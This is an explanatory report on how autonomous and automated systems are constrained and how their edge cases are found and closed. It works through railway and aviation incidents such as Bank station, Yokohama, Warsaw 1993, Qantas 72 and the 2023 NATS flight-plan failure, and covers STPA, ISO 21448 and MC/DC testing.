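# Constrained behaviour and edge cases in autonomous systems

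## What does it mean to constrain an autonomous system, and what is an edge case?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues a goal set by people and selects its own actions, without a person approving each one. Driverless trains and cars, inspection drones and underwater survey vehicles all fit this description to some degree. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an autonomous system from an automated one more by its surroundings than by its intelligence. A robot in an assembly plant may run by itself all day, but it counts as automated because engineers control everything around it and can predict all its behaviour. Autonomy, under this definition, involves surroundings that are complex and unpredictable.

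The makers of an autonomous system must decide in advance how it will behave in situations they have not thought of. They can constrain the system so that fewer of these situations arise or cause harm, and they can search for them before the public encounters them. An edge case is a situation that both efforts miss.

A driverless train is a convenient example because its main safety rule fits in a sentence: the train may move only if the track ahead is clear and its doors are shut. On a fenced line, it is close to the automated end of the scale, so any difficulties that appear there will be at least as severe on a city street.

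### The rule for the train

That sentence is a specification: a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough for someone to check behaviour against it. Each condition in it is a requirement. In logical shorthand, at every moment,

moving → (track clear AND doors shut)

where the arrow reads "only if". The rule is incomplete even so, since a train that never left the depot would satisfy it perfectly. Engineers therefore pair safety properties (something bad never happens) with liveness properties (something good eventually happens), which in this case means that the train does depart once both conditions hold. Many specifications also take what Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe as an assumption/guarantee form: provided that certain things are true of the world, the system guarantees certain others.

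A constraint is a limit on behaviour that the design enforces, whatever the rest of the system does. For example, a train's door interlock is a circuit that withholds traction power until the doors register as locked. A specification can contain many rules that no mechanism enforces, so writing a rule does not by itself create a constraint.

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which the system has to work. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain", and the definition quoted by Leahy and colleagues covers weather, geography, time of day and road features. For the train, it might be one fenced line, up to a certain speed, in winds below a certain strength. Outside those conditions the guarantee no longer holds, and the system needs a fallback, which is a safe action or state. A train can usually stop, though it should not do so in a burning tunnel, and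 an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A device that monitors the brakes can detect the change, but somebody still has to work out whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to easier roads or halt, and then check that choice.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, such as that the train never draws power while the door circuit is open. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people need in the real world. For the train, that includes asking whether "track clear" and "doors shut" are the right conditions for moving safely, and whether others are needed.

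### Where to put the limits

Engineers can restrict a system's surroundings, its outputs or its task. Railways restrict the surroundings when they fence the track, or build a wall with doors along the platform edge so that nobody can fall in front of a train. These changes reduce the number of things that can go wrong, and the operating domain is the written record of them.

Restricting outputs means blocking certain commands without changing the system's environment. The interlock does this regardless of how the control computer arrived at the command to go. A runtime monitor, a simpler part that checks another part's outputs during operation, applies the same idea to subtler limits, such as a minimum distance between a robot arm and a person.

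A third way to constrain a system is to limit its task and leave some decisions to people. A central computer drives the trains on London's Docklands Light Railway, but a member of staff on board decides when to close the doors, according to *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (2017), an inquiry by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Similarly, DAISY, a hospital triage system in Farrell and colleagues' case studies, suggests diagnoses, tests and referrals, but the clinician makes the final judgement.

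Farrell and colleagues report that most existing systems operate in bounded settings, with restricted contact with people, simplified functions or carefully controlled assumptions, and that many are reliable only under those conditions. They argue that in many cases the limits are deliberate engineering choices that make deployment feasible, safe and certifiable. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that works behind a fence on a solar farm. The claim rests on the judgement of about thirty participants at a workshop in June 2024, who considered eleven case studies, some of them prototypes or competition set-ups, and did not count deployed systems. It is a credible description of current practice, though that practice may reflect what regulators will accept as much as what the engineering requires.

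### Broken parts and missing requirements

An edge case is a rare situation, or combination of conditions, that the design handles wrongly or that nobody checked the design against. This is different from a breakdown. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the vocabulary of dependable-systems engineering, in which a failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour and a fault is its cause. The fault may be a broken part or an oversight in the design. If it is an oversight, the system can do harm even when every part works as its makers intended.

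A death in Boston in April 2022 belongs to the first type. The doors of a Red Line train closed on a man as he stepped back onto the platform, and the departing train dragged him to his death. *Passenger Fatality Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority*, a summary from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the probable cause as a short circuit in the door interlock, which let the train draw power with the door obstructed. The rule against drawing power with an obstructed door was sound, but the interlock that enforced it failed.

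At Bank station in London, on 6 February 2017, the doors did everything their specification required. They closed on the drawstring of a passenger's coat, and the train left four seconds later, pulling the coat off her back. She was unhurt. The specification called for the doors to detect a test block 30 mm wide and 60 mm deep. When RAIB tested them they did far better than that, detecting rigid objects as thin as a 1 mm steel ruler. But the system registered an obstruction only through extra current in the door motor or slow travel of the door, and a drawstring simply bends around the rubber edges. The missing requirement was one about thin, flexible things. (The last line of defence also failed, for a more ordinary reason. The member of staff was working from the front of the train and relying on a CCTV screen that did not show the leading door.)

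Bloomfield and Rushby call the Boston type a "component failure". They call unforeseen interactions among correctly working parts a "system failure", and point out that the requirements those parts meet may themselves be faulty. "Requirement failure" is a plainer name for cases like Bank, where the parts met inadequate requirements.

The two can also combine, as they did in Yokohama on 1 June 2019, when a driverless train set off from a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer stop about 24.5 metres away. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the sequence to two cables, F and R, which carried the direction of travel to the motor controllers. The controllers responded to them like this:

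| Cable F | Cable R | Response of the motor controller |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Drive outbound |
| Dead | Live | Drive inbound |
| Live | Live | Trigger train protection |
| Dead | Dead | Keep the previous direction |

Vibration had worn the insulation of cable F against a steel rail until the cable broke. The order to go outbound should have made F live, but because F was broken, both direction cables were dead. In that case, the specification required the controllers to keep the stored direction, which was inbound because the train had come in to the terminus. The specification did not cover what should happen if a command to apply power then arrived. When that command arrived on a separate cable, the train drove the wrong way.

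Two other devices might have caught the mistake. Equipment at the station compared the ordered direction with the train's reported direction, but the report came from a different pair of cables, which correctly read "outbound". The detector for backward running needed a live F or R cable as its reference, and neither was live. Six other Japanese operators of driverless lines had systems that compared several sources and kept the train still if they did not match. This line had no such check on the command that reached the motors.

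A part did break, but a broken wire is an ordinary fault that a railway should withstand. On this line's older trains, which did not store the direction, the train would probably not have moved. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the vehicle manufacturer thought the stored direction mattered only in braking, while the maker of the motor controller assumed that a power command would arrive only after the direction had been checked. Each assumption was reasonable for ordinary trains. The operator and the vehicle manufacturer held 32 design-review meetings without studying what would happen if the direction signal failed.

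### Why verification cannot reveal a missing requirement

Suppose engineers prove mathematically that a train never draws power unless its door circuit reads "locked". Call that statement S. What passengers need is something else, R: the train never moves off with anyone caught in its doors. Getting from one to the other takes a third statement, A, which is about the world: whenever the door circuit reads "locked", nobody is caught. The whole argument has the form

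(S AND A) → R

Verification can establish S, and a good proof does so for every case the model covers. At Bank, A was false, and nothing in RAIB's evidence suggests that S was. Verification compares a system with what people have written down, and nobody had written anything about drawstrings, so more work on S would not have revealed that A was false.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that statements like A, the assumptions about the environment, are often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job. They note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot, because it depends on hazard analysis. This is a search for circumstances that carry an unacceptable risk of harm, and how good it is depends on the skill and experience of the people doing it. Leahy and colleagues add that designers cannot model an aspect of the environment that is unknown to them, so they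 rely on their expectations of what might happen.

Writing requirements precisely does prompt people to notice gaps. In one project that Farrell and colleagues describe, a team wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris, but it took experiments on a physical test rig to expose gaps between requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation and what the hardware could do. Bloomfield and Rushby also include in verification a check that anything in the finished system that no requirement called for does no harm. This check seems well suited to catching the stored direction in Yokohama, which the train did not need in order to run, but it cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought of.

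Finding the gap does not close it either. Nine years after the Bank incident, RAIB's *Summary of Learning 03* (2026) still warns that door systems cannot always detect thin objects, and that trains can drag whatever is trapped. In the incident described in RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), the door system did not detect a passenger's hand, and the driver did not know it was there. After Bank, RAIB reminded staff to make a final visual check before departure. For a train with no staff, someone has to turn that check into a requirement and build a sensor that can meet it.

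### How rare is rare enough?

Because no one can promise that a system has no edge cases left, engineers offer assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence that harmful failures stay below a stated rate. The best-known rate comes from aviation. Failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which works out at roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same figure appears in the European Commission's railway risk assessment rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015), where "highly improbable" means at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour and "improbable" at most 10⁻⁷. Showing that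 a failure is that rare is a hard statistical problem.

Missing requirements are hard to fit into such targets. Engineers can estimate how fast a cable will wear out from how other cables have worn. A door that cannot detect a drawstring has no comparable rate, because it will miss the drawstring every time. The European Commission (2015) calls this a "systematic failure", one that recurs under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, and it counts flaws in the specification among the possible causes. How often people get hurt then depends on how often that combination occurs, which nobody can estimate for a combination they have not imagined.

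Whether autonomous systems can reach rates like these depends on the answers to three questions. Must somebody write down the acceptable behaviour and enforce it, or could something else, for example training and a long record of safe use, justify the same confidence? How do engineers find and resolve edge cases if verification does not reveal the requirements they forgot? How much has this work cost the industries that have done it longest?

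## How do edge cases arise and get closed in automation that follows written rules?

When automation follows written rules, investigators can compare a rule with the inputs it received and see which line was wrong or missing. Aviation is a good source of examples because aircraft and control centres record those inputs. In each of the four incidents below, a rule depended on something its makers had taken for granted.

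### Warsaw, 1993: a stand-in for "on the ground"

An airliner slows down on a runway in three ways. Panels on top of the wings, the ground spoilers, tip up to destroy lift and press the wheels down. Reversers redirect engine thrust forwards, and brakes act on the wheels. Spoilers and reversers can be dangerous in flight, so the designers of the Airbus A320 locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. They inferred that state from two things they could measure, the load on the main landing gear and the speed of its wheels. The conditions appear in the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). With the arrow again reading "only if", they were:

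spoilers extend → (both struts compressed) OR (wheels on both sides above 72 knots)

reversers deploy → (both struts compressed)

A strut, the shock absorber in a landing gear leg, needed a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress far enough to register. The brakes followed a separate condition, which also depended on wheel speed.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 reached Warsaw as a weather front arrived. Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. During the approach the wind shifted behind them. At touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, and there was water on the runway. The pilot was banking slightly to counter a crosswind, so the aircraft touched down on its right wheels first.

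| Time after first contact | Event | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Right landing gear registers contact | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 4 s | Crew select full reverse thrust | 1,112 m | 164 knots |
| 9 s | Left landing gear registers contact | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 s | Spoilers fully up | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 14 s | Reversers at full power | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
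| 31 s | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

It hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

The aircraft covered 755 metres in the nine seconds before the left strut compressed. The commission calculated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop, so braking earlier could well have saved it. The alternative condition, wheel speed, did not help because it also required both sides, and the commission thought the tyres were probably aquaplaning (skating on a film of water) from the beginning.

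High speed kept the aircraft's weight on its wings rather than its struts, and water can stop wheels from spinning up. The rule was therefore most likely to keep the spoilers and reversers locked during a fast landing on a wet runway, when a crew most needs to slow down.

Investigators reconstructed all this second by second from the flight recorders. They attributed the accident to the crew, who had continued a landing they could still have abandoned, and added that the aircraft's design had limited what the crew could do. The pilots could not override the lock even in an emergency. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override and consider allowing more reverse thrust. It also wanted the operating manual to show how much extra runway a faster approach requires.

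### Qantas 72, 2008: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, grows too large. To prevent this, the flight control computers of an Airbus A330 can push the nose down by themselves. Three separate units supply the computers with air data so that one faulty unit should do no harm, and an algorithm filters out false readings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), this algorithm was generally very effective, but it could not handle the case when one unit produced several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

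A simplified filter shows why the spacing between spikes could matter. Suppose that after any sudden jump, the filter holds the last good value for a fixed time, then returns to the live reading. A single brief spike is over before the hold ends, but if another spike arrives just as the hold ends, the filter passes it through as a genuine reading.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began to send out intermittent false values. ATSB investigators found that the other two worked correctly throughout. Two minutes later, spikes in the angle of attack data got past the filter in the flight control computers, which pitched the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A milder pitch-down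 followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

Explaining the spikes took far longer than explaining the pitch-down. The investigators tried to reproduce them in other units and, Australian Aviation reported, arranged a flight around a naval communication station near Learmonth in case its transmissions were to blame. They concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, as if it had sent an altitude marked as an angle. They could narrow the trigger only to "a single, rare type of internal or external trigger event" acting on slightly susceptible hardware. The fault had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation. It had led to a pitch-down only once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340.

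Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the maker of the units improved their ability to detect faulty transmissions.

### Britain, 2023: two places called DVL

Air traffic controllers need to know where each flight will enter and leave their airspace. In Britain, a system called FPRSA-R works this out from the flight plan. NATS, the company that runs it, receives the plans from Eurocontrol, which manages the European network and adds waypoints (named positions along the route) to the airline's original plan. FPRSA-R looked for the waypoint where a flight entered British airspace, then the one where it left. It accepted an exit point only if the same name appeared in the airline's original plan.

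At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the FPRSA-R system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned from an independent panel, retraces what happened next. FPRSA-R found the entry point correctly. It rejected two possible exit points, SITET and ETRAT, because neither was in the airline's plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The airline's plan included DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, so it put the flight's exit from British airspace well before its entry.

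Following its rule for impossible results, FPRSA-R raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach a controller. The backup system took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected itself too, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

Staff then entered flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour, whereas automatic processing handled 800 in a busy hour. Restarting FPRSA-R did not help, because the system that fed it kept the troublesome plan at the front of a queue and resent it at every reconnection. After four hours NATS engineers called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, whose staff saw in the logs that one message kept arriving. They had it moved to a separate queue before anyone understood what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last flight restrictions ended at 18:03.

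The failure caused no reported safety incident, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers. The trade journal ITIJ's *New CAA interim report investigates air traffic control failure* gives the CAA's breakdown: 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours and another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

At Bank station, nobody had thought to write a requirement about drawstrings. NATS did have a requirement about duplicate names, but the coding proved more complex than Frequentis Comsoft expected, and the program lacked the logic that would have ignored the Devil's Lake entry. Nobody noticed the omission, which was a failure of verification.

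Both companies maintained that testing could not reasonably have revealed the problem. The failure required a combination of six attributes in one flight plan, which had not occurred in the more than 15 million plans FPRSA-R had handled. The panel replied that it would have expected tests of the duplicate-name requirement. The panel's argument is stronger, because more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, and a tester working from the requirement would have constructed a route with a repeated name without needing to predict this particular flight.

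NATS quickly added filters to block plans with the same combination of features, and installed a permanent correction on the night of 18 September.

### The A320 fleet, 2025: a number that changed in memory

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly descended without a command. The autopilot corrected the descent within seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. The suspected cause was one of the computers that move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose.

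Almost every program relies on the rule that a number read from memory is the same number that was stored there. Energetic particles can break this rule by flipping a stored digit from 0 to 1 or back, so designers of critical computers add protection, such as check digits that no longer match if the data changes. After analysing the JetBlue event, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness was specific to a computer called ELAC B running software version L104. In the worst case, according to a passage quoted by AirInsight, the elevators might move far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) traced the susceptibility to a software update.

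EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November, effective the next day. It required operators of some 6,000 aircraft to make sure that the computers were serviceable before flying again, as reported in Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Most aircraft needed only a few hours' work to return to the previous software version, according to *Airbus A320 Software Rollback Accelerates After Solar-Radiation Risk Identified* on the news aggregator Particle.news. In 2026 EASA replaced the directive with one that allowed alternative ways to comply.

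The evidence on cause is weaker here than for Warsaw or Qantas 72. EASA relied on a preliminary assessment by Airbus, and AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* quotes the agency as calling the computer's malfunction "a possible contributing factor". EASA acted because of what the weakness could do to an aircraft, without waiting for proof that it had caused this incident.

### What the rules took for granted

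Like Bank, each of these incidents involved a false assumption, but the assumptions differed in kind, and engineers would have to look for them in different ways.

At Warsaw the assumption concerned a proxy, a measurement that stands in for a physical state. The door at Bank station had the same weakness because it used extra current in its motor as a proxy for a trapped passenger. Engineers can question a proxy by asking what else might produce or suppress the reading, and whether that becomes more likely when the rule matters most. They need to understand the physical setting to do this, because they couldn't learn from the text of the A320's rule, for example, that a wet runway and a strong tailwind tend to occur together.

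The Qantas filter and the Yokohama train both depended on timing. The train's motor controllers were safe only if a power command never arrived before someone had checked the direction. Timing assumptions are hard to spot because designers seldom write them down as requirements. They tend to remain as a constant in the code or as the usual order of events. Once someone notices one, it is fairly easy to test by varying the interval or the order and watching the output.

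A uniqueness assumption, such as one name for one place, should be the easiest to catch, because a search of the waypoint database can find repeated names without anyone having to imagine the problem first. The British failure shows that catching the assumption is not enough if the specified protection is then left out of the code.

Studying the control rules alone would not have helped with the A320, because even faultless rules can act on a corrupted number. Engineers also have to consider the machine that runs the rules, and what each rule would do if any of its inputs changed without being detected.

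Spare equipment offers little protection against a mistake in a rule. The British system had two computers in separate rooms with separate power supplies, which would have helped in a power cut, but both ran the same software and so failed in the same way. When the panel asked why the backup did not use different software, NATS replied that it does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but that elsewhere the main obstacle is the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second program. On Qantas 72, two of the three air data units were right, but the aircraft still pitched down because the same algorithm processed all the readings.

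### Four ways to close a case

Once engineers know about an edge case, they can change the rule, exclude the condition from the operating domain, detect the condition and fall back to a safe behaviour, or accept the case and state why.

How well a fix works depends a good deal on which rule the engineer changes. After Qantas 72, Airbus redesigned the algorithm to handle spikes of false data whatever their cause. Nobody had identified what triggered the spikes, so a repair aimed at the trigger would have been guesswork. The redesign allowed the Australian investigators to say, as quoted by FlightGlobal, that people could be confident the same type of accident would not happen again, though that confidence does not extend to other types of accident.

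Excluding a problematic input or configuration is often quicker than correcting the system. The filters that NATS installed after the August failure kept FPRSA-R from receiving the kind of flight plan it could not process, though they did not correct FPRSA-R itself. NATS engineers could add them without the manufacturer's help. EASA's directive likewise took one combination of hardware and software out of service until operators had replaced or modified it.

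Flight 2904's landing at Warsaw shows how an exclusion can fail when no constraint enforces it. The tailwind exceeded the 10-knot landing limit in the aircraft's manual, so the flight was outside its operating domain before it touched down. The cockpit displayed the wind, but the crew did not act on it, and the tower was passing on outdated wind reports.

FPRSA-R detected a problem and fell back by disconnecting itself. This kept the corrupt route from reaching controllers, and flights stayed safe, but the response was far out of proportion because one bad plan stopped the automatic processing of every other plan in the country. NATS defended the design by saying that the software could not tell whether the fault lay in one plan or in many. Frequentis Comsoft added that later messages amend earlier ones, so discarding one might corrupt those that followed. Both points are reasonable, but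 the panel still thought the system should have been able to set the bad plan aside. The panel's case became much stronger in June 2024, when NATS ran tests and found that the original 2018 version of FPRSA-R would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the rest.

The fourth option, acceptance, is defensible when it rests on an argument that other people can check. The panel asked whether NATS should keep enough staff to enter flight plans by hand during a long failure. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the automatic system's capacity would take about 200 extra people through the busiest seven months of each year, at £10.75 million annually. It also argued that so much typing would introduce an unacceptable number of errors. The panel agreed that such a large expansion was not justified, but asked NATS to look at cheaper improvements.

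The financial half of NATS's argument is weaker than it first appears. The failure cost £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would roughly pay for themselves if they prevented one such day every seven to nine years. They could not have prevented all of the disruption, which makes the return somewhat worse, but cost alone is not enough to rule them out. The error rate matters more, because it would mean accepting a risk to safety in order to reduce delays.

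These options can be combined. NATS filtered out the dangerous plans while it prepared a correction, and kept the manual fallback throughout. After Qantas 72, one change made the units better at detecting faulty data, and another made the flight computers better at withstanding it.

### Why a fix needs regression testing

Any change to a working system can break something that used to work. Regression testing means repeating, after each change, the tests the system passed before. The history of FPRSA-R shows why regression testing matters and why it may not be enough.

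The 2018 version omitted the logic for duplicate names by mistake, but it had a separate check that would have detected that the Los Angeles plan's route made no sense. In 2021 Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the software for an unrelated purpose, to accommodate a change in how aircraft could route through the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick. The new version left out this check, so both protections were now missing. NATS had not known the check existed until it ran the old software again in 2024. The CAA chose not to audit the 2021 change because it thought the change was unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

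Ordinary regression tests would probably have missed this, because they cover only the situations somebody thought to include, and people don't write tests for a protection they don't know they have. A stronger method is to run the same inputs through the old and new versions and investigate every difference. But even replaying every plan NATS had ever received would not have exposed this difference, because none contained the combination that caused the failure, and somebody would have had to invent a plan that did.

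The A320 update poses a similar problem. On a healthy computer, software that is vulnerable to corrupted memory can pass every test its predecessor passed. The difference appears only if testers corrupt the memory on purpose.

Closing a case therefore includes adding it to the permanent set of tests, so that a later rewrite cannot reopen it unnoticed. The July 2024 addendum to the panel's review went further, welcoming the CAA's intention to make sure that FPRSA-R can keep running despite other processing errors, including unforeseen ones.

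A fix can also create a new edge case. An obvious fix to the Warsaw rule would be to release the spoilers when either strut is compressed, instead of both. On flight 2904, they could then have risen about nine seconds sooner. But if an aircraft touched down on one wheel and bounced, the spoilers could come up and make it lose lift in the air. The commission also asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which raises the related question of what happens if a crew uses it in the air. Similarly, a filter that ignores suspicious angle-of-attack readings for longer would stop more false spikes but might delay the response to a real stall. In a well-known case, software added to correct the Boeing 737 MAX's handling could itself push the nose down on a false reading.

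Engineers therefore test a fix both in conditions where the system should now act and in conditions where it must still refrain. This is harder when the fix is urgent, as when a company sends corrections to a fleet of robotaxis already carrying passengers. On the afternoon of the British failure, with hundreds of thousands of people waiting, NATS still spent about an hour processing test flight plans and checking the results before it returned FPRSA-R to service.

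Reverting to the previous software was a quick, less risky fix for the A320 because that version already had a service record and predated the newly found weakness. It meant losing whatever the update was supposed to improve, and it was possible only because the old version was known not to have that weakness. Reverting was not an option after Qantas 72, because the limitation was in the algorithm the fleet had used all along.

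## How are edge cases looked for before a system is released?

The investigators of the aviation incidents worked back from an event to the rule behind it. Before release, engineers have no event to start from, so they have to choose where to look. They can reason about how the design might do harm, run the system on selected inputs, use a computer to explore every state of a simplified copy, or use a program to search for failures in simulation. Each method requires someone to first supply a list of hazards, a set of parameters, a model or a definition of failure. The search can be very thorough within the limits set by that input, but it seldom finds edge cases outside them.

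### Asking when a command would be dangerous

In many older methods of hazard analysis, analysts take a system's components one at a time, ask how each might break and trace the consequences. Such an analysis could have covered the short circuit in Boston, but not the drawstring at Bank, where nothing broke. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) focuses on the commands that control the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) instructs analysts to name the hazards they want to prevent, draw each controller with the commands it sends and the feedback it receives, and then identify when each command would be unsafe.

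They list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the command "apply power" on a driverless train, these might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The train stays in a tunnel that is filling with smoke |
| Given | The train pulls away with someone's clothing trapped in a door |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Power arrives before anything has confirmed the direction, as in Yokohama |
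| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Power stays on after the train should have begun to brake |

In the handbook, each entry has five parts: a controller, a type, a command, a context and a hazard. The second row, written out in full, is "the control computer (controller) provides (type) the command to apply power (command) while a door has trapped a passenger's clothing (context), so the train moves off with someone attached to it (hazard)".

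The context must describe the true state of the world, even if the controller's information is wrong. An analyst who wrote "while the door circuit reads 'obstructed'" would have described a case that the interlock already handles. After writing down the true state, the analyst asks why the computer would apply power in it. It would do so because the door cannot sense a drawstring, so the door circuit reads "locked". Having found the false assumption at Bank, the designers can add a better sensor or another check before departure.

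This is easy with hindsight. An analyst working before the incident would have had to write "clothing" where "a passenger" might have seemed enough, and then think of clothing thin enough for the sensor to miss. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories as provably complete, which is plausible, but no provably complete list exists for the contexts. In one of their own examples, a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries in Washington state, the motion of the boats triggered the devices, and nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived. An analyst could have asked when the command to disable the car would be unsafe and still not have thought of a ferry.

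STPA is more convincing when someone on the project already knows the missing fact. The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. According to Leveson and Thomas, engineers expected the sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software also began reading the sensors early, to spread the load on the processor. It probably treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. An analyst using STPA would ask what could make the software shut off the engines too early, which would lead to the sensors and the false signals that engineers already expected.

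Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in less time. They are advocates of the method, though, and for evidence they refer readers mainly to presentations at workshops on STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) object in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, only a small portion of which are edge cases. Engineers then need some way to decide which to test.

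### Known and unknown, hazardous and harmless

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers specification gaps and the limits of sensors and algorithms. Broken parts and programming faults fall under a companion standard, ISO 26262. According to ISO's draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended. One of the draft's examples of a specification gap is a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified them. An annex explains how to apply STPA to automated vehicles.

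ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four areas:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Hazardous** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Before February 2017, a drawstring caught in a train door would have been in area 3, which covers unknown hazardous situations. The incident at Bank moved it to area 2, which covers known ones, and it stayed there for as long as the doors could not detect it. A situation remains hazardous after it is discovered until the system or its operating domain is changed to make it harmless.

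*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the standard requires different evidence for the two hazardous areas. Engineers evaluate the risk of known situations directly and modify the function until that risk is acceptable. For unknown situations, they need statistical testing to be confident enough that the remaining risk is low. The size of an area represents the number of situations in it, not how dangerous they are. A manufacturer could reduce the danger more by removing one hazard that occurs every day than by removing a thousand that hardly ever occur.

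When engineers estimate how often a hazard occurs, the standard requires them to allow for statistical dependence between being in a situation and meeting the condition that triggers the hazard, so they cannot simply multiply the two rates. Suppose that one landing in 50 is unusually fast and one in 20 is on a very wet runway. If these were independent, they would coincide once in 1,000 landings. But if bad weather causes both, and half of the fast landings are on very wet runways, they coincide once in 100. At Warsaw, the same weather front brought both the wind and the water.

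Manufacturers must keep looking for hazards after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they must set up field monitoring before release, and this monitoring includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk made at release was accurate.

### Covering a rule with fewer tests

Hazard analysis produces requirements, and engineers then have to test whether the program meets them. Even short rules produce many combinations of conditions. Suppose a train may apply power only if the track is clear (A) and either the doors are locked (B) or a staff member has turned an override key (C). The rule is A and (B or C), and its three conditions can combine in eight ways.

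Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, asks for less. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition alone changes the outcome. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | A: track clear | B: doors locked | C: override on | Power allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

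Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least 11 tests for a rule with ten separate conditions, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Aviation guidance calls for MC/DC, despite its cost, in software whose failure could be catastrophic.

MC/DC is good at exposing conditions that have no effect or the wrong effect. If a programmer left out the override, for example, test 4 would fail. But two sets of tests can both achieve full MC/DC coverage even though only one of them finds a dangerous mistake. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote (A and B) or C. All four tests would still give the expected answers, and they would also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty rule. Yet with the override key turned, this program would let the train move onto an occupied track. Changing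 test 2 so that the track is occupied, the doors are unlocked and the override is on would preserve the coverage and expose the error.

Coverage also measures only code that exists. The British flight-planning software had no logic for handling duplicate waypoint names, so there was no condition for a coverage tool to mark as untested.

### Ten parameters, a million cases

A system's surroundings can vary in many more ways than a short rule accounts for. If ten parameters, such as weather, light and road type, describe a driving situation and each has four possible values, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, distinct cases. Running them all at one minute each would take about two years, and ten parameters would still describe a street only crudely.

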